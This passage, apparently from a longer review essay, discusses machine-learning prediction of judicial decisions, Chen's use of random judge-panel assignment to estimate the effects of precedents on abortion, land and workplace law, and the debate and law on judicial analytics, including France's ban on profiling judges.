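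Zambrano takes this as evidence that judges have stable personal approaches, not that they are hasty. The figures probably overstate the gap somewhat, because they compare the best of many models with a single model. The mother won in two-thirds of all rulings, so a judge who nearly always chose the mother would be easy to predict for the same reason a harsh asylum judge is.

Decisions can be predicted accurately even when judges spend months on a case, as Supreme Court justices do. Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on fifteen years of Supreme Court data, and it correctly forecast 82 percent of the cases in the term that began in October 2024, the same accuracy as the full asylum model.

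In *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases*, Raman, Vera and Manna (2022) go further than Chen and conclude that the political climate and differences between judges matter more than the merits of a case. They analysed nearly 6 million immigration proceedings and attribute 58.54 percent of the variability in decisions to these two factors. But they had no data on the merits, so they could not make that comparison. They also calculated their measures of both factors from the decisions that the measures are supposed to explain.

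### Measuring what a ruling does

Chen's other use of prediction is to measure how a precedent affects the people who live under it, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether a judge was careful. Three obstacles make these effects hard to measure.

Rulings may follow social trends, as when a court expands abortion rights in states that were already relaxing their laws. Different areas of law also change together. The Supreme Court based *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 abortion decision, on a constitutional clause that it had once used to protect freedom of contract, so it can be hard to tell which area of law caused an effect. Precedents also influence which disputes reach court. If the law strongly favours plaintiffs, people with weaker claims will sue, and plaintiffs may win no more often than before.

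Medical researchers get around such problems by assigning treatments at random. Judges can't assign rulings at random, but chance affects which three judges a court draws from its pool. Suppose a circuit has 20 judges, ten of them appointed by Democratic presidents, and hears four abortion appeals in a year. The four panels have 12 seats, and Democratic appointees should fill six of them on average. If they happen to fill eight, their share is 67 percent instead of the expected 50.

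If 14 of a circuit's 20 judges are Democratic appointees and they also fill eight seats, they have slightly fewer than the 8.4 expected. Chen's method uses the difference between the actual and expected numbers because presidents choose the pool of judges and their choices reflect political trends, while the random draw from that pool should not.

He puts this difference into a two-stage model. In simplified notation, for circuit c in year t:

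Law(c,t) = a + b × Z(c,t) + controls + error

Outcome(c,t) = α + β × PredictedLaw(c,t) + controls + error

Z is the difference between the actual and expected shares of Democratic appointees, and Law is the share of rulings that favour one side, here the pro-choice side. The first equation predicts the rulings from the draw of judges. The second estimates how the outcome changes with those predictions rather than the rulings themselves. Z is an instrument, which means that it varies by chance, shifts the rulings and affects the outcome only through them. The controls include the state, the year and whether the circuit heard any relevant case.

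To illustrate the equations with invented numbers, suppose a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of Democratic appointees raises the share of pro-choice rulings by 5 points and lowers the share of states with a compulsory waiting period by 1 point. Then β is −1/5, so moving from no pro-choice rulings to only pro-choice rulings would reduce the share of states with waiting periods by 20 points.

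Machine learning helps in the first stage, because party is not the only characteristic that predicts votes. In church and state cases, for example, Chen found that rulings favoured separation more when panels had more Jewish appointees, but that the expected number of such appointees made no difference. A program can choose the most useful predictors from many such characteristics. With enough characteristics, though, some will fit past rulings by chance, which would let social trends distort the estimates again, so the program has to discard weak predictors.

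### Abortion, land and the workplace

Chen reports that a pro-choice ruling made states 18 percent less likely to have each of several restrictions on abortion, including mandatory delays and parental notification. He does not make clear whether he means 18 percent or 18 percentage points. The effect appeared within a year, and state laws did not change before the rulings. If the courts had merely been following a trend, the laws would probably have begun to change earlier.

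Chen admits that part of the effect is probably "mechanical", since a court that strikes down a state's waiting period removes that restriction directly. He thinks the effect is too large to be entirely mechanical, but the article does not separate this direct effect from any influence on other states. The estimates also come from the period when *Roe* was law. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2022, so the estimates can't be used to predict what a similar ruling would do now.

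With Susan Yeh, Chen applied the method to eminent domain, the government's power to take private land. They found that rulings in the government's favour increased both economic growth and inequality, which would give both sides in *Kelo* supporting evidence. Another study by Chen found that rulings for plaintiffs in sexual harassment cases led more employers to adopt policies against harassment and reduced gender inequality at work. All of these studies were still working papers when the article appeared.

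### How random the variation is

The method works only if researchers can correctly calculate the expected makeup of panels, which is harder if some circuits depart from random selection, as Chilton and Levy found. If semi-retired judges sit more often in certain months, researchers who assume that every judge has an equal chance of sitting will wrongly attribute the extra seats to luck. This error would bias the results if those months also had different cases or state laws. The absence of any change before the abortion rulings is some evidence against such bias.

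Random assignment looks more secure in the district courts. Mahari and Lera tested 18,355 sets of assignments there, each covering one judge, one type of case and one decade, and only 0.7 percent departed from chance. Chen also proposes using the randomly assigned trial judge to predict whether a case will be appealed. Researchers could then ask what would have happened if *Roe* had never been brought, as well as if it had gone the other way.

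Chen says the luck of which judges are assigned in one area of law will be unrelated to that luck in another. This is only roughly true, because a panel usually hears several cases in one sitting. A panel that leans left by chance in an abortion appeal will also lean left in the employment appeal it hears the same morning. This may not matter much over a year, but circuits often hear few cases in a given area.

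Even if panels were assigned perfectly at random, the estimates would apply only to rulings that depend on which judges are assigned. When any panel would reach the same decision, the assignment doesn't affect the ruling, so the method can't measure the ruling's effects.

Chen also proposes using the behavioral anomalies as instruments, but most of them come from courts whose decisions don't set precedents. Immigration judges cannot set them, as Raman and colleagues point out, and criminal sentences don't either. Football results and birthdays might help to measure how a decision affects the person who receives it, but not the wider effects of a precedent on everyone else.

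The main anomaly in the circuit courts is the election cycle, which is a doubtful instrument because elections affect society directly, through campaign promises, public spending and new laws. Most states elect legislators on the same day as the president, and those legislators then vote on the abortion restrictions that Chen wants to explain. A presidential election also happens in every circuit at once, so year controls would absorb its effect unless Chen combined it with something that differs between circuits, such as the party balance of the judges.

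### Removing bias and using it

The tension Chen admits concerns b, the number that links the draw of judges to their rulings. As judges' decisions become more alike, b approaches zero, and at zero the method cannot estimate anything. Chen hopes that knowing the consequences of their rulings will make judges less indifferent to them. If learning those consequences from the method also led judges to agree more often, the method would become harder to use again.

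Economists could still study past rulings, and a reform that removed only the effects of football and birthdays would leave the differences in legal philosophy that make panels useful as instruments. But those differences are also unfair by Chen's own standard, because they make the likely outcome of a case depend on which judge hears it. Courts that met this standard would provide no new experiments of this kind, so economists would need another way to study new legal questions.

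## Who may analyse judges: the ethical debate, the law and the article's reception

In the 2018 article, Chen uses predictions to study judges and the effects of their rulings. In his companion chapter, he also proposes giving the predictions to the judges themselves. Lawyers and the public want the same data for other purposes, and the objections depend a good deal on who uses it.

### Telling judges what a model predicts

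*Artificial Intelligence Could Lead to a More Equitable Judiciary*, a January 2019 post from UNC School of Law, discusses the working-paper version of Chen's proposal. It quotes his suggestion that "the predictions made by a model decision maker" could make rulings less arbitrary. Judges would see the model's prediction before ruling, along with any bias a program had found in their earlier decisions. Chen would also train judges to read statistics and to understand how irrelevant factors affect rulings. He thinks that telling judges how predictable they are may be enough to change their behaviour.

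As evidence, Chen cites *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* (2013), in which Pope, Price and Wolfers found that racial bias among professional basketball referees fell once the referees knew about it. The referees had learned of it from press coverage of an earlier study, so the result is better evidence for publishing findings of bias than for showing a judge a forecast before each ruling. A judge who wrongly refuses asylum may also never learn of the mistake, whereas referees can watch replays of their bad calls.

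The effect of showing a judge a forecast depends on whose rulings the model was trained on. Suppose a program shows an asylum judge a 90 percent chance that the next application will be denied. If the model was trained on her own rulings, the figure describes her habits and may prompt her to read the file again. If it was trained on the rulings of all the judges in her court, the figure describes what her colleagues would probably do, and following it would bring her closer to the average. That would reduce the disparities Chen complains about, but it would improve her decisions only if the average judge is right more often than she is, and it would pass on any bias her colleagues share.

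McGill and Salyzyn (2021), in *Judging by the Numbers*, expect some pressure of this kind from any widely available statistics on judges. A judge whose record looks abnormal may begin to decide more like the others, perhaps without noticing. In their view, whether this is bad depends on the case and on how much variety one thinks a common law system should allow. They also imagine judges adding particular phrases or citations to their opinions to improve their scores, much as companies write web pages to rank higher in search results. This is speculative, but they point to research showing that American judges contending for a Supreme Court seat vote more often as the president would like.

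It is not known whether analytics adds to the existing pressures on judges. In *The Regulation of Judicial Analytics*, Cesta (2024) knew of no empirical work on the question. He cites a survey of 142 Australian judges in which none raised analytics as a threat to judicial independence, though they may not have been forthcoming. He would expect more concern in the United States, where websites rate judges and business groups rank courts.

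Cesta reports the argument of two other legal scholars, Steponenaite and Valcke, that judges shown a statistical prediction during a case may defer to it because a machine produced it, a tendency known as automation bias. Even a judge who resists this tendency may no longer look impartial to the losing side. Steponenaite and Valcke suggest training judges to evaluate such predictions, but Cesta points out that nobody has shown that the training would work.

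The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI that helps a court to interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. A forecast given to a judge before a ruling would probably fall into this class. A profile of a judge sold to a litigant's lawyer probably would not, because no court is using it. According to the Council of Europe, the rules for high-risk systems were postponed from mid-2026 and will apply from December 2027.

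### Selling profiles of judges to litigants

Experienced lawyers have always known something about the judges they appear before, and companies now sell that knowledge as data. According to McGill and Salyzyn, the companies advertise information such as which precedents and wording a judge finds persuasive, how long the judge takes over a certain kind of motion, how often higher courts reverse the judge and how likely the client is to win. One company offers "outcome analysis by gender and race". In a 2020 survey of 163 professionals at large law firms, 70 percent of the firms were using legal analytics, a broader category that includes these tools. LexisNexis, which sells such tools, helped run the survey.

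The obvious objection to such a tool is that it lets clients benefit from exploiting a judge's bias. Suppose a landlord's lawyers discover that the judge assigned to their case is unusually hard on tenants who fall behind with the rent. They have no reason to report this and will probably offer the tenant a worse settlement, which she may take if her own lawyer knows the judge's reputation. The bias has then affected a case the judge never decided, so it won't show up in later studies of rulings. Random assignment makes it harder to choose a judge, but as Cesta notes, lawyers can still use the data in settlement talks once they know which judge they have.

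McGill and Salyzyn are more sympathetic to litigants who try to avoid a judge. They suggest that litigants could hardly be blamed for wanting another judge if reliable figures show that the one they have punishes members of their group more harshly than the merits warrant. They also expect more motions to disqualify judges for bias. Canadian courts presume that judges are impartial and have regularly held that differences in outcomes alone do not rebut this presumption. But the legal test is whether a reasonable person would suspect bias, and McGill and Salyzyn agree with the Canadian scholar Sean Rehaag that overwhelming statistics could sometimes meet it. Rehaag had studied 23,000 requests for court review of refugee decisions and found that the share individual judges allowed to proceed ranged from 1 to 77 percent.

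An Australian applicant tried this argument after losing a migration case before Judge Street of the Federal Circuit Court in 2015. According to Cesta, the applicant produced a sworn statement that the judge had rejected 252 of 254 similar applications. The appeal failed. Four years later, university researchers found that he had rejected 830 of 844, and that higher courts had overturned 91 of those decisions. The press reported the figures widely, and this time the court announced that the judge was receiving mentoring. The reversals are more telling than the rejection rate, which could reflect weak applications, because in each reversal a higher court found something wrong with the decision.

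Access to such figures is uneven. McGill and Salyzyn estimate that commercial tools cost at least several hundred dollars a month, partly because people still have to clean the data. The company Lex Machina spent about 100,000 hours cleaning the records for its first database. Steponenaite and Valcke argue that an advantage available only to richer litigants may violate the right to a fair trial, which requires that each side have a reasonable opportunity to present its case. The argument is plausible, but it applies equally to expensive lawyers, whom courts tolerate. Cheap analytics might narrow the gap by giving poorer litigants some of the knowledge that good lawyers have.

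McGill and Salyzyn predict that the tools will become cheaper, and worry that bad ones will then reach the public. A program might report that a judge denies bail to 80 percent of minority defendants without showing that the judge has heard only five cases. They also fear that people will use the statistics mainly against minority judges, who already attract unusual scrutiny. One remedy they propose is voluntary certification, in which experts would test each product and give the good ones a mark of quality. They doubt that such a small market could pay for this and tend to prefer a free public tool run by a non-profit organisation, modelled on CanLII, the free database of Canadian law funded by the country's lawyers and notaries.

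Cesta makes a good criticism of certification. A quality mark would help against misleading figures, but it could also make it easier for lawyers to exploit a judge's habits, because an accurate profile is more useful for that than an inaccurate one. He also asks why a government would pay to compete with established companies, though he accepts that a public tool would at least draw people away from poor ones.

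More broadly, he complains that scholars have proposed remedies without knowing how serious the harms are. They have found reasons to worry about misinformation, conformity and unequal access, but have done very little to measure these harms. He suggests, for example, testing whether people believe an article with false statistics about judges more readily than one that makes the same claim without numbers. He argues that without such evidence, nobody can say what good regulation would look like. He makes an exception for voluntary ethical guidelines, which restrict nobody, but doubts they would stop a careless journalist.

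These writers are less demanding about the evidence on judges themselves. Cesta cites Chen's 2018 article as an example of research into the benefits of judicial data, and to support the points that analytics can expose bias and reveal extralegal factors. He does not test its findings. McGill and Salyzyn cite the companion chapter and mention weather, meal breaks and football as influences that studies have tracked. They wrote before Spamann's critique of the temperature study appeared, but ten years after the first objections to the research on meal breaks. The UNC post also repeats several of Chen's results without questioning them. All three cite Chen's work for the claim that judges are biased, then discuss what should follow from that claim.

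### The French ban

France has gone furthest in restricting this research. A 2016 law required its courts to publish their decisions online free of charge. That year Michaël Benesty, a tax lawyer who knew machine learning, published an analysis of asylum rulings and helped create SupraLegem, a free website where anyone could compare judges. Some judges rejected nearly every applicant, while others rejected few. Malcolm Langford and Mikael Madsen describe these events in *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) and call the evidence of bias compelling because the samples were large and the cases randomly distributed. Such figures show that the outcome depended on the judge, but not which judges were wrong.

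Judges sent Benesty many emails, and a union of administrative judges published articles against his site, SupraLegem. He now plays down the comparison of judges. Writing as pommedeterresautee in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, he says that he and a colleague built SupraLegem to search for tax decisions and that judges' names did not improve its models. But McGill and Salyzyn quote a 2019 account in which he described judges of the same court, some with rejection rates close to 100 percent and others with very low rates. Calculating those rates required knowing which judge had decided each case.

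An official inquiry into open court data heard from the judges' unions in 2017. According to Benesty's summary of the hearings, three unions warned that people would label judges as for or against foreigners, seek out favourable courts and put pressure on individuals. A fourth, the Syndicat de la magistrature, opposed removing names on principle and said judges should not hide.

Parliament chose to leave the names in the published decisions and restrict their use. Since March 2019, nobody may reuse the identity data of judges or court clerks "with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting" how they do their work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, according to the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l’évolution de l’open data des décisions de justice* (2025). The words "or effect" make the ban very broad, because a researcher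 could break the law without intending to rate anyone.

The French ban would rule out most of Chen's methods if he applied them to French judges. His study of French defendants' birthdays would probably still be allowed, since it can compare hearings on different dates without identifying the judge. But the research on the gambler's fallacy, the models of asylum rulings and the method for measuring the effects of precedent all depend on knowing which judge decided which case. Cesta names Chen's article as an example of the academic work that the ban covers, although nearly all the judges in it are American. He adds that people can still publish the success rate of plaintiffs in a particular court, because that doesn't require naming a judge.

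Some research on individual French judges continues. Zambrano, for example, replaced the names of the custody judges with pseudonyms to comply with French privacy law. It is unclear from the wording of the ban whether pseudonyms are enough, because someone still has to use the names to group the rulings by judge, and the result is an analysis of how those judges work.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, accepted the government's reasons for the ban. It said that profiling could lead to pressure on judges and to strategic choices of court that would distort the justice system. French judges had also argued that published statistics would push them towards the average. Langford and Madsen accept, as the European Court of Human Rights has, that a state may protect its courts from unfounded attacks, but they object that the ban goes much further than it needs to. Read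 literally, it covers even a traditional law article that attributes a doctrine to a particular judge. They conclude that the ban violates freedom of expression and that its main purpose seems to be to prevent embarrassment over inconsistent rulings. McGill and Salyzyn think a similar law would be indefensible in Canada, where someone could be imprisoned under it for counting each Supreme Court judge's dissents.

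The argument from choice of court is weaker than it sounds, since the ban leaves court-level statistics legal, which are what a litigant needs to decide where to sue. Harassment is a more serious concern, but the ban is poorly suited to preventing it. The working group behind the ministry's report heard more than 60 people and found that most threats against judges occur around the trial, before the decision goes online. It identified only one confirmed case that resulted directly from online publication, in which fellow holidaymakers demanded that a judge explain his decisions. They needed only his name and his rulings, which a ban on statistics does not hide.

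The ban has clearly affected companies, as the working group found that French legal publishers and technology firms avoid profiling judges. Many witnesses still thought the protection inadequate, because nobody really monitors compliance and anyone with an internet connection, including people abroad, can now easily produce such profiles. In July 2025 the group recommended, almost unanimously, that courts remove the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from the decisions they publish online. Companies and researchers could pay for a licence to use fuller versions. But the group's draft law keeps the ban, so a researcher who paid for the judges' names might still not be allowed to compare the judges.

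In 2026, the French parliament considered a criminal justice bill whose Article 10 would have hidden the identities of judges, prosecutors and clerks in online decisions. In June, *Amendement N° 26* (K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues, 2026) proposed deleting the article, citing open data, and the National Assembly agreed. *Amendement N° 94* (Thiébault-Martinez, Allemand and colleagues, 2026) proposed extending the ban on profiling to lawyers, arguing that they were exposed to the same kind of rating as judges, but it lapsed. Neither amendment would have allowed researchers to compare judges by name.
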